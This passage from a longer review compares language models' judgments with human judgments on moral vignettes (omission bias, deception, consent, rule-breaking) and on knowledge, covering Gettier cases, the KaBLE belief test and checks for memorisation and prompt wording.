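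The label "means" doesn't always fit the harm, either. Closing the park is arguably a means to improving it, but the residents' disappointment is not, since the renovation would go just as well if nobody minded. GPT-4, which wrote the stories, could not reliably produce a means version and a side-effect version together, so the researchers generated them separately. The two versions of a scenario may therefore differ in other details, though people rated their outcomes as about equally good or bad. A stricter test would use pairs in which only the causal role of the harm changes and the word "means" never appears. Nobody appears to have run such a test on the leading models of 2026.

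### Inevitable harm and personal force

Whether the harm was avoidable had a larger effect on people's ratings than either of the other factors, and both models' ratings shifted in the same direction. In the MoCa stories, GPT-4, Claude v1 and GPT-3.5-turbo were also much more likely than the other models to judge harm permissible when the victims would have suffered it anyway.

Both the comparative and dyadic accounts can explain this result. On the comparative account, if the residents were going to lose their park whatever Noor did, her renovation left them no worse off, so there is less to object to. On the dyadic account, lower intention should mean less wrongness, and people also rated inevitable harm as less intended. Varshney's version of the dyadic account also includes a check in which people imagine that the agent had no such intention and ask whether outside factors would have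 caused the harm anyway. If so, they regard the event as a tragedy rather than wrongdoing. Only a direct question about whether Noor harmed the residents, preferably with an accidental version for comparison, would help decide between the accounts.

Personal force means causing harm with one's own body, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley instead of throwing a switch. People generally find such harm less permissible than harm caused without personal force. On the MoCa stories, only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 showed this tendency, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did not. However, *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that the two text-davinci models reproduced the contrast between personal and impersonal dilemmas. Both findings could be right, because the dilemmas came from a different set and "personal" dilemmas may differ from "impersonal" ones in more than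 the use of force.

In MoCa, judgments also depended on who benefited from the harmful act. People were more inclined to permit the act when it saved the agent as well as others. Text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 leaned the other way and favoured acts that helped only others, while Claude v1 was closer to people. Nie and colleagues note that this difference may be desirable, since a model has no life of its own to protect. People also hold others to a more altruistic standard than they follow themselves, and a model trained on human preferences might learn that standard.

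### Acts, omissions and the tendency to answer "no"

People often judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. Fränken and colleagues expected to find it in people but report no credible effect. However, their published interval for permissibility excludes zero and, as printed, means that people rated acts as slightly more permissible than omissions. The models showed no clear difference between acts and omissions. The researchers suggest that their omission stories were unusual because the agent failed to stop another person instead of letting events take their course.

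Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report a much stronger result in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. In the rest, which set the greater good against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people.

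In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, names GPT-4o as the exception.

Asking about the same choice in two opposite wordings helps separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Suppose your friend is about to put down a badly injured deer. A model answers "no" to "Do you stop him?" 80% of the time, and "no" to "Do you let him go ahead?" 60% of the time. Answering "no" to the second question means stopping him, so the model chooses inaction in 80% of its answers to the first question but only 40% of its answers to the second. Averaged over both wordings, it chooses inaction 60%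 of the time and says "no" 70% of the time, so it leans towards both, and more towards "no".

Even the lean towards inaction might only reflect a preference for ending the deer's suffering. To check, the researcher has to reverse the default, so that the friend waits to be asked and doing nothing leaves the deer alive. If the model's answers still lean towards inaction, the preference is for inaction itself, whatever happens to the deer.

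Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built 218 pairs of dilemmas with the default reversed in this way, including the one about the deer, and tested eight models. They counted a pair as showing omission bias when a model chose inaction in both versions. Gemma-3-12B did so in 55% of pairs, GPT-4o-mini in 45%, and the newer Qwen3.5-27B in 16.5%. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6.3%, but it made the opposite mistake in 22.7% of pairs, intervening in both versions.

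However, "no" means inaction in both versions of every pair, so a model that merely tended to answer "no" would get a high score for omission bias. Given what Cheung and colleagues found, some of the 55% may well come from this habit. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher had given conflicting answers, and the average rate was 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random sample of all their valid pairs. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether any of these models is more biased than people.

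In Cheung and colleagues' third study, 491 people and the models judged everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases, while the human participants showed neither. "Amplified" is therefore a fair description of the results on classic dilemmas but not on everyday ones.

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, and they conclude that both biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots. That would fit what Nie and colleagues noticed when they read GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude v1's explanations of a few moral verdicts. These models tended to avoid intervening even when it would save more people, unless the person at risk was the agent. As with the side-effect effect, though, a base model might show no bias only because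 it is bad at answering questions.

A model's habit of answering "no" can also affect the measured weights of the other factors in this section. If the habit lowers the chance of "yes" equally in both versions of a story, the factor's weight stays the same. But if a model already answers "no" almost every time, a factor that makes the act worse can barely lower the rate of "yes" any further, so its effect is hidden. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. Small differences between factor weights are therefore not very reliable when they come from studies with different wording.

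### Deception

Deceiving someone can be harmful, harmless or helpful. Almeida and colleagues gave the models they tested in 2023 three stories about deception, each with versions in which it seems forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In one story, a doctor deceives a patient who asks about her son. In the forbidden and permissible versions, she is dying and her son has just been killed in an accident. The deception seems forbidden when she would want the truth but the doctor is too busy to comfort her, and permissible when she has less than an hour to live and he wants her to die peacefully. In the obligatory version, she is recovering from a heart attack, her son has only broken his leg, and the news would kill her.

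Only GPT-4 and Gemini Pro gave enough usable answers. Across the nine versions, GPT-4's average verdicts correlated with people's at 0.96, and Gemini Pro's at 0.82. GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time in the forbidden and permissible versions, while 10% to 40% of people gave a different answer in each version. In the obligatory versions, both models were less likely than people to answer that deception was required. Gemini Pro was also more likely than people to answer that deception was permissible in some cases that people clearly thought forbidden.

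The answer options already described the act as deceiving, so these verdicts concern when deception is allowed, not what counts as deception. The versions also differ in several features at once. Between the permissible and the obligatory version, the speaker changes from a doctor to a sister, the woman's prospects improve and the bad news becomes less serious. The high correlations therefore show that the models can rank these situations much as people do, but not which feature the models respond to.

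### Consent

Consent can determine whether harming someone is wrong, as with the boxer. Almeida and colleagues did ask whether this concept applied. Their stories, taken from work by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, involved consent to medical treatment, to sex or to the police entering a home. The person who agrees either thinks the decision through, could do so but doesn't bother, or is incapable of doing so.

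In Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's study, people's judgments of valid consent seemed to depend on whether a person was able to reflect, whether or not they actually did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the careless but capable person received an average rating of 6.38 for valid consent, the careful person 5.98, and the person incapable of reflection 4.78. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers say the usual academic view is that only autonomous consent is valid, which might lead one to expect a careless decision to count for less than a careful one.

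GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all rated the careless person's consent as less valid than the careful person's. Only GPT-4 also reliably distinguished the careless person from the one incapable of reflection. No model's average ratings correlated significantly with people's across the nine combinations of condition and setting. Almeida and colleagues left out Claude 2.1 because it gave no usable answers about sex.

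Average ratings also differed, at 5.70 for people, 6.18 for GPT-4, about 4.2 for Gemini Pro and 2.22 for Llama 2. On average, Llama 2 did not rate even a careful adult's consent as valid. GPT-4 rated consent to a police search highest of the three settings, while people rated it lowest. Almeida and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may give too much weight to the person having said yes.

The three models treated a careless decision as less valid, which put them closer to the academic view than people were. They may have learned this view from legal and philosophical writing about consent, where it is common.

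## Do models distinguish knowledge from true belief?

If philosophical writing can shift a model's verdicts about consent towards the academic view, it could do the same for verdicts about knowledge. Philosophy courses routinely teach one definition of knowledge together with the stories that refute it.

### Smith and the ten coins

On the best-known definition, knowledge is justified true belief. As Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, set it out, a person knows something if and only if:

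1. she believes it;
2. it is true;
3. she is justified in believing it.

The third condition rules out lucky hunches. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land heads does not know that it will, even if it does.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to this definition. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Then Smith gets the job and discovers that he has ten coins in his pocket too.

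Smith believed that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. He had good evidence, since the company president had told him Jones would get the job and he had counted Jones's coins himself. The belief was also true, because Smith got the job and happened to have ten coins in his own pocket. All three conditions hold, so the definition implies that Smith knew. Gettier judged that he did not, because Smith's evidence was about Jones and the belief was true only by luck.

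Knowledge is a convenient concept for comparing a model's verdicts with its definitions. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief is short and famous, so a chat model can presumably recite it, and applying it to a Gettier story takes only three checks. Most philosophers say the person in the story lacks knowledge, which contradicts the definition. "Cause" and "intentionally" have no comparable textbook definition. People may also have conflicting intuitions about knowledge. *Trope analysis and folk intuitions* remarks that many people find both the definition and the Gettier verdict intuitive. It cites a suggestion by Earlenbaugh and Molyneux that people have one set of intuitions about cases and another that comes from general principles.

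A language model's training text contains both the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and Gettier's refutation of it. A model asked what knowledge is may well give the definition and add that Gettier showed it to be incomplete. It may also have memorised his story of the ten coins, so less famous stories make a better test, provided there are human verdicts to compare with the model's.

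### How people judge lucky true beliefs

In 2015 John Turri and colleagues tested a story about Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal as a red speckled ground squirrel. In the Gettier version, it is the only such squirrel among many animals of an almost identical species, so Darrel could easily have been wrong. An ordinary version doesn't mention the other species. With 98 participants across the two versions, they found no statistically reliable difference in how many people said Darrel knew what he had seen. They concluded that a failed threat to the truth of a judgment does not significantly affect whether people view it as knowledge.

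Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and added two stories of the same kind. Gerald sees a real barn among convincing fakes, and Emma picks out a real diamond among imitations. Each story also had a third version in which the belief was false. Every participant read all three stories, each in a different version, and marked a scale from 0 to 100 to show whether the character only believed the claim or knew it. Most ratings fell near one end or the other, so the researchers sorted them into two categories.

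The study covered 19 countries and territories and had 4,724 participants according to its abstract, or 4,826 according to its method section. Hall and colleagues excluded nearly half of the 9,440 people who completed the survey, mainly for not answering all the comprehension questions correctly. The table shows how often the remaining participants attributed knowledge.

| | Ordinary case | Gettier case | False belief |
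|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel (squirrel) | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald (barn) | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma (diamond) | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three stories | 57% | 43% | 18% |

People attributed knowledge less often in the Gettier version of every story. They attributed it about 57% of the time in ordinary cases and 43% in Gettier cases, a difference of 14 percentage points, so the weight of this kind of luck is only −0.14. The abstract's "1.86 times more likely" is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. Calculated directly from the percentages, the odds ratio is roughly 1.75 (57/43 divided by 43/57). The published 1.86 comes from a statistical model that also allows for differences between stories and between participants.

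Nearly as many participants called the belief reasonable in the Gettier cases (93%) as in the ordinary cases (95%). But they were more likely to attribute the character's success to luck in the Gettier cases, and those who did so were less willing to call the belief knowledge. Among participants who credited luck, the share attributing knowledge fell from 38% in the ordinary cases to 31% in the Gettier cases, and among those who credited ability, it fell from 73% to 66%. Each drop is about half the overall difference of 14 points, which fits the idea that the Gettier cases make people less likely to attribute knowledge partly by making success look lucky. Participants answered the question about luck after the one about knowledge, though, so their first answer may have influenced the second.

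The answers Hall and colleagues collected hardly varied from place to place. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* likewise describes demographic variation in Gettier verdicts as negligible, citing work by Edouard Machery and colleagues. An early study had reported that Western participants denied knowledge in Gettier cases more often than East Asian participants, but it was small, and later studies did not find the difference. Adha did find differences between nationalities for the word "lie".

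The story makes a much bigger difference. Even in the ordinary versions, where luck played no part, 71% said that Darrel knew but only 35% said that Emma did. Readers may doubt that Emma could recognise a diamond, and Hall and colleagues suggest that people's impressions of the character affect their verdicts. Verdicts on other Gettier cases vary even more. *Knowledge attribution, socioeconomic status, and education* found that 72% of its British participants attributed knowledge in one Gettier case, about a watch, and 25% in another, about a car.

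### What would it take for a model to match people?

People's verdicts on Gettier cases vary, so it matters a great deal which answers a model is compared with. A model that gave the textbook answers, saying that each character knows in the ordinary case and doesn't know in the Gettier case, would disagree with most people about Emma's ordinary case and Darrel's Gettier case. Its weight for luck would be −1, about seven times the human weight.

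Another model might ignore luck and answer that Darrel and Gerald know in both versions and that Emma does not know in either. Its answers would match the majority's in all six cases without showing any Gettier effect, although the majority in Gerald's Gettier case was only 50.4%.

Leaving out the ordinary version would also make support for Gettier's verdict look stronger than it is. Only 18% of people said that Emma knew in the Gettier case, but almost two thirds denied that she knew even in the ordinary case, so the fake diamonds don't explain most of the denials. A model that denied knowledge in both versions would seem to match people's judgments if the researcher tested only the Gettier version.

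The squirrel, barn and diamond stories also differ from Gettier's own in a way that could help to separate two repairs of the definition. One repair requires that the person didn't rely on a false belief, and the other that she couldn't easily have been wrong. Smith doesn't know on either repair, since he reasons from the false belief that Jones will get the job. Gerald is looking at a real barn, and arguably his belief that it is a barn doesn't depend on anything false, although Hall and colleagues classify his story as an inference from a false belief. So Gerald probably knows on the first repair, but he doesn't on the second, because he could easily have looked at a fake. If a model attributed knowledge to Gerald but not to Smith, its answers would fit the first repair better, and a researcher would need both stories to see this.

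A third kind of story varies the stakes, meaning how much depends on being right. Suppose Priya remembers that the pharmacy is open on Sundays, and it is. In one version she needs shampoo, and in the other her son needs insulin. Her memory is equally good in both, so if justification depends only on her evidence, the justified true belief account implies the same answer for both. Philosophers disagree about whether she needs better evidence to know when a mistake would do more harm. A fair pair would have to keep Priya's confidence the same. Otherwise, a reader might assume that a worried mother feels less sure, and answer "no" because she lacks the belief rather than because the stakes are higher.

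There is little direct evidence on how models judge any of these cases. Nie and colleagues tested causal and moral stories, and none of the eight human studies that Almeida and colleagues repeated was about knowledge. Hall and colleagues have published their vignettes, so a researcher could give all nine versions to a current model in separate conversations, with the same comprehension questions that the human participants answered. The researcher should also word the question about knowledge in more than one way. After each story, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between saying that Darrel "knows" and saying that he feels like he knows but "doesn't actually know". The Gettier effect appeared with this question too, but critics of earlier studies have argued that such a question pushes people towards denying knowledge. Models might be more susceptible to this than people are.

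### KaBLE and the difference between believing and knowing

There is more evidence on the simpler question of whether models can keep track of someone's false beliefs. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a test called KaBLE, with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and gave it to 15 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

KaBLE uses short templates instead of stories. Each template takes a statement, such as a fact from history or medicine or a false version of one. With p standing for the statement, the tasks include questions such as these:

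- **Fact:** Is it true that p?
- **The user's belief:** I believe that p. Do I believe that p?
- **Someone else's belief:** James believes that p. Does James believe that p?
- **The user's knowledge:** I know that p. Is it true that p?

The right answer to the question about the user's belief is "yes", whether or not p is true. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when p was true and 64.4% when it was false. The journal version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covered 24 models and found a larger drop for DeepSeek R1, from over 90% to 14.4%.

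Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain these errors. The most recent of the 24 models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. Their ability to spot a falsehood may even contribute to the errors. The publisher's press release of the same title (Nature Asia, 2025) describes models correcting the user's mistake instead of acknowledging that the user believed it.

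Models did much better on false beliefs held by a third person than on those held by the user. Accuracy was 95% against 62.6% for the newer models in the journal version, and 79% against 52.5% for the older models. If these models could not separate belief from truth, they should have had trouble with both. A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning has taught them to correct users. A chat assistant can easily take "Do I believe that p?" as a request to check p, since the literal question is odd when the user has just said that they believe p. This explanation is still a guess. It would help to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions, and to try a clearer question, such as "Setting aside whether it is true, what did I say I believe?"

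### Does "know" require truth?

Philosophers call knowledge "factive", which means that nobody can know something false. A person can believe that Paris is in Italy but cannot know it. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models lack a robust understanding of this feature. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not score items in which the user claims to know something false, such as "I know that Paris is in Italy. Is it true that Paris is in Italy?"

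They had a reason to leave these out, since two answers are defensible. A model that accepts the user's claim to know something should answer "yes", because what she knows must be true. A model that relies on its own information should answer "no" and, if it understands "know", should also deny that she knew it, but the question doesn't test for that denial.

Items with true statements are easier to score but reveal less. If the user says that she knows Paris is in France, a model can answer "yes" because knowledge implies truth, or because it recalls where Paris is and ignores the word "know". A wrong answer is no easier to interpret, because the model may have had the fact wrong.

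A better design would state the facts and ask whether a character knows something. For example, suppose Maria looked up a shop's opening hours this morning and believes that the shop is open. In one version the shop is open, and in the other it has closed early because of a burst pipe. The question in both is "Does Maria know that the shop is open?" The model doesn't need outside information to answer. If it treats knowledge as requiring truth, it should answer "no" to the second version every time.

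People sometimes attribute knowledge of something false. In the false-belief versions used by Hall and colleagues, 18% of participants did so, even though they had correctly answered the comprehension questions about what the character was really looking at. Some may have been describing how things seemed to the character, much as people sometimes say they "knew" their team would win a match it lost. A model that never attributed knowledge of a falsehood would satisfy the philosophers' requirement that knowledge be true, but would apply it more strictly than these participants did.

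The journal version appeared in November 2025, but DeepSeek R1, one of the models tested, came out that January, so the results don't describe the leading models of late 2026. Accuracy on James's false beliefs rose from 79% in the older models to 95% in the newer ones, which suggests that current models may make few mistakes on that task. Performance on the user's own false beliefs is harder to predict, since DeepSeek R1 did far worse than GPT-4o despite being newer.

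### Experts disagree about the definition

A researcher who checks a model's stated definition of knowledge against an expert one has to choose which experts to ask. For *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated five definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

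| Knowledge is… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic notion that cannot be broken down into others | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| belief reached through intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

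The survey included only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so each percentage could be off by 13 to 16 points, and the gap between 47% and 57% for justified true belief may be due to chance. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their statement of the last definition put some people off. They also left out a demanding part of the first definition, that a person must believe whatever follows from what she knows. Still, about half of the philosophers agreed with the justified true belief definition, which most of their profession thinks Gettier refuted.

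The philosophers' favourite definition was the one based on intellectual virtue, which was designed to deal with Gettier cases. Linda Zagzebski, the philosopher who proposed it, illustrates the idea with a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but finds a man guilty on fabricated evidence. Unknown to the judge, someone has switched the accused with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. The outcome was correct, but not because he acted well. Smith likewise reasoned carefully but reached a truth only by accident, so on Zagzebski's account he didn't know that the man who would get the job had ten coins.

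The two definitions therefore give opposite verdicts about Smith, yet some respondents must have agreed with both. Among the philosophers, 47% agreed with one and 62% with the other, a total of 109%, so at least 9% agreed with both. Among the computer scientists, the overlap was at least 14%. These respondents may have read the statements as rough descriptions instead of exact conditions. People and models may also give rough descriptions when a researcher asks them to define a word, so a definition that conflicts with a verdict may only be loosely worded. Experts also don't agree on a definition that could be used to mark a model's definition right or wrong, so it is more useful to compare a model's verdicts with its own definition.

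Fierro and colleagues were mainly interested in a different question, whether language models themselves know anything. Many philosophers doubt that they do, and on that view a model could apply the word "know" to Smith and Gerald exactly as people do without knowing anything. When asked whether current models know things in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in both groups accepted that a model could know something in theory.

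In an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, whether the model knows something depends on the definition of knowledge. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals on the strict version of the true-belief definition, under which a person's beliefs must not contradict what she knows. They conclude that it does know this on the justified-true-belief definition, because when they asked for a step-by-step explanation, it correctly listed the features that make a platypus a mammal and added that platypuses lack some of the usual ones.

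## Could the agreement with people come from memorised cases, wording or sampling?

A model may answer that Smith didn't know about the ten coins simply because that answer appears many times in its training data. The chairman cases and the motion-detector stories also appear in published papers, along with figures for how people judged them. The phrasing of a question or the order of the options might also steer a model towards the human answer. Researchers who treat a hundred runs of one model as a hundred participants can overstate their findings.

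### New stories about old rules

The most direct way to check for memorised cases is to write new ones that the model can't have read. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, did this for the concept of breaking a rule, in a project with 13 models and five experiments. When people decide whether someone broke a rule, they consider both its text (what its words forbid) and its purpose. The two can conflict, as when a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing its customers and a blind man comes in with a guide dog.

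Nunes and colleagues took published stories about four rules and wrote a matching new story for each. These are the stories about the restaurant:

| Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? | Published story | New story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Joe brings his unruly dog | Vicky brings her noisy dog |
| Yes | No | Derek, who is blind, brings his guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a service dog |
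| No | Yes | Bill brings a naughty monkey | Paula brings a squawking parrot |
| No | No | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh has lunch with a friend |

The other rules banned vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals, so each set had 16 stories. In the first experiment, 115 people each read one set and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the character broke the rule. The researchers also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B 240 times each. The training data of these models ended in May 2024 or earlier, before the new stories went online.

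Breaking the text and defeating the purpose each raised the ratings of people and all four models in both sets of stories. Among people, breaking the text added 3.08 points in the published stories and 2.78 in the new ones. Nunes and colleagues had tried to match the two sets and had not predicted this drop. The effect of text was also smaller in the new stories for every model, ranging from 2.62 to 3.54 points, compared with 3.08 to 4.2 in the published ones. The researchers call this striking because the models seem to have responded to a difference between the sets that is hard to put into words.

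The coincidence is limited evidence. The drop among people was only 0.3 points, and chance would produce one that large about 4% of the time. The four models learned from similar text and may well react alike, so their agreement in direction is closer to one observation than to four independent ones. The models also gave purpose more weight in the new stories, but Nunes and colleagues report no such shift for people.

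Their second experiment gives better evidence against memorisation. They gave both sets of stories to four newer and cheaper models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. All four correlated more closely with people on the new stories than on the published ones. If these models had been recalling published human answers, the match should have been closer on the published stories. The new stories were online by the time of this experiment, but GPT-5 Mini's training data also ended in May 2024, so at least that model can't have been trained on them.

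### What new stories leave open

These results make it very unlikely that the models recalled a memorised answer to a particular story. The models could still have relied on other kinds of memory, because the new stories stay close to the old ones. The guide dog becomes a service dog and the monkey becomes a parrot, but the four rules stay the same. The ban on vehicles in a park is also a stock example in legal philosophy. A model could have learned from many discussions of such rules that an assistance dog is the standard exception.

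*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. It concludes that rewording the questions deals with word-for-word memory, but that only new material can reveal what it calls distributed memorisation. The distinction is less clear for concepts. People also learn what counts as breaking a rule from examples and discussion, and nobody says they have merely memorised it. Memorisation is a concern only if a model can't apply what it learned to a case that differs in a way that matters.

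Agreement on famous cases could still come from word-for-word memory. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that can do this can probably also recall the chairman cases and what they are famous for.

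A model that recognises a study does not necessarily answer more like people. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments on everyday reasoning into a common format and gave them to 50 models. They also showed models the materials of published experiments, without internet access, and asked for the title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 18, and Claude Opus 4.7 5. For each of these models, the similarity between the recalled and real titles had a correlation of about 0.1 with how well the model matched people, which was not distinguishable from zero. However, a model can remember a story and its usual answer without remembering the paper's title.

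### Stories that look the same but mean something else

Nunes and colleagues reworded their stories without changing the meaning. The opposite test changes the meaning but keeps most of the words, so that a model relying on familiar wording gives the wrong answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes such a test, with 30 short moral scenarios. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and in the altered version "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people rated the original −2.94 on average and the altered version 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were almost the same, at −3.90 and −3.82.

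Each of 374 people rated either the original scenarios or the altered ones. Across the 30 pairs, the two groups' mean ratings differed by 2.20 points on average. The average difference was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about ten million answers from psychology experiments. Correlations between the models' ratings and people's were at least 0.97 on the original scenarios and between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones.

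This seems to contradict the rule experiments, where models did respond to meaning. A noisy dog and a well-behaved service dog both break the text of the rule, but the models rated them differently. One likely reason is that the rule stories state the rule's purpose and describe the animal's behaviour, while the beard scenario depends on a single letter. Some of the altered scenarios are also bizarre. In one, a person closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", which a model might treat as a mistake, although the instructions said odd wording was not an error. That doesn't explain every case, though. People were close to neutral about someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children, but GPT-4o-mini rated this 3.81.

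These four models were already behind the frontier in 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026. The method would work well on famous vignettes. In an altered chairman case, for example, the chairman could make his usual speech about not caring and then cancel the programme, while a rival company goes ahead and harms the environment. If a model's output still described the chairman as having harmed the environment intentionally, it would be a response to the familiar speech.

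### Changing the instructions and the scale

Agreement can also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* reports an extreme example from GPT-3.5 in 2023. The model nearly always gave the chairman maximum blame for the harm and maximum praise for the help. With the answer options in reverse order, it still gave maximum blame in 94% of runs, but it gave no praise at all in 96%. People are readier to blame the chairman than to praise him. GPT-3.5 lacked this difference with the original order and exaggerated it with the reversed one. The same change took GPT-3.5 from answering as a strong conservative in 99.6% of runs to answering as a strong liberal in 99.3%.

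Nunes and colleagues checked for this problem in their second experiment. They used four system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Two were short and only described the model as a participant in a study, and two added detailed rules about the format of the answer. The researchers also reversed the scale in half of the runs, so that 1 meant strong agreement and 7 strong disagreement. If a model tended to answer 6 or 7 to certain stories regardless of what the numbers meant, reversing the scale would have reversed its verdicts.

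These changes affected how strongly text and purpose counted, but both factors kept an effect in the same direction. The correlation with people's average ratings was at least 0.775 for every model, system prompt, scale and set of stories, with a median of 0.91. However, the results exclude many runs, because the researchers stopped a run if the model failed a question that checked whether it was following instructions, and they dropped unclear answers. Gemini 3 Flash lost nearly 40% of its possible answers as a result. Failing the check removed whole groups of stories, so it probably didn't favour one version over another, but the results describe only the runs in which Gemini followed the format.

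In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) also found that rewording had little effect on the verdicts of five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model gave the same verdict to both wordings of a moral scenario in at least nine of ten pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise rate. Both studies kept the direction of the question fixed, so they wouldn't have detected the tendency to answer "no" that other researchers found in moral dilemmas.

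### Telling a model to hurry

Nunes and colleagues also used a timing instruction, which matters to people but should make no difference to a model. In an earlier study, Flanagan and colleagues made some participants judge rule stories within 4 seconds and others wait 15 seconds. Breaking the rule's text raised the share of "yes" answers by 48 percentage points among the hurried participants and by 66 among those who waited. Defeating its purpose raised the share by 39 points among the hurried participants and by 24 among the others. One explanation is that people's first reaction is moral, and that a delay gives them time to suppress it.

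In the third experiment, Nunes and colleagues added a reminder about the 4 or 15 seconds to each story. The models answered with a single number either way, so the reminder did not reduce their computing time. They reasoned that a model reproducing the published results would shift its answers as people had, while the reminder would not affect the answers of a model that had mastered the concept.

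The choice of reminder made no difference to the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but it did affect those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. When a character broke only the text of the rule, 54% of Gemini's answers with the hurry reminder were that he had broken the rule, compared with 70% with the delay reminder. Claude's figures were 89% and 98%. Both shifts match the human pattern. When a character defeated only the rule's purpose, Gemini's answers hardly changed and Claude's shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

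The fourth experiment repeated this with the four cheaper models, and the reminder shifted the responses of all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same way as people, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 shifted in the opposite direction, giving purpose more weight after the delay reminder. The shifts also appeared under some system prompts and option numberings but not others. For instance, the change in the weight Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to text was statistically reliable in four of six subsets of the data. Each subset was smaller than the whole, however, so a weak effect would be undetectable in some of them anyway.

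Either reaction is hard to interpret. A model that plays a participant and reads that it has 4 seconds might reasonably answer as a hurried participant would. Nunes and colleagues recognise this possibility, and they count ignoring the reminder as a sign of mastery. But a model might also shift because it predicts hurried people well, even with no memory of the original study, and it might ignore the reminder because it overlooked it. The models weren't simply replaying the published pattern, since several of them moved against it.

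### Why 100 answers are not 100 participants

Suppose 60% of people would answer "yes" to a question about a story. A random sample of 24 people would typically miss that figure by about ten percentage points, and a larger sample would usually come closer. Now suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time. A hundred runs would give roughly 70%, and a million would give almost exactly 70%, which is still ten points too high. The model therefore estimates the human figure about as accurately as a random sample of 24 people, however often it runs.

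*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses data to decide how many simulated answers a researcher should count. For yes-or-no questions, it interprets that number as how many real people the model represents.

Runs of a model also don't differ from one another in the way people do. In the lying study described earlier, 42% of participants said that Samantha had not lied. Some of them may hold a stable view that a lie must be false, and they would then give the same answer to other stories of the same type. A model that answers "no" in 42% of separate runs might show the same split on every story without any run consistently answering "no" across the stories.

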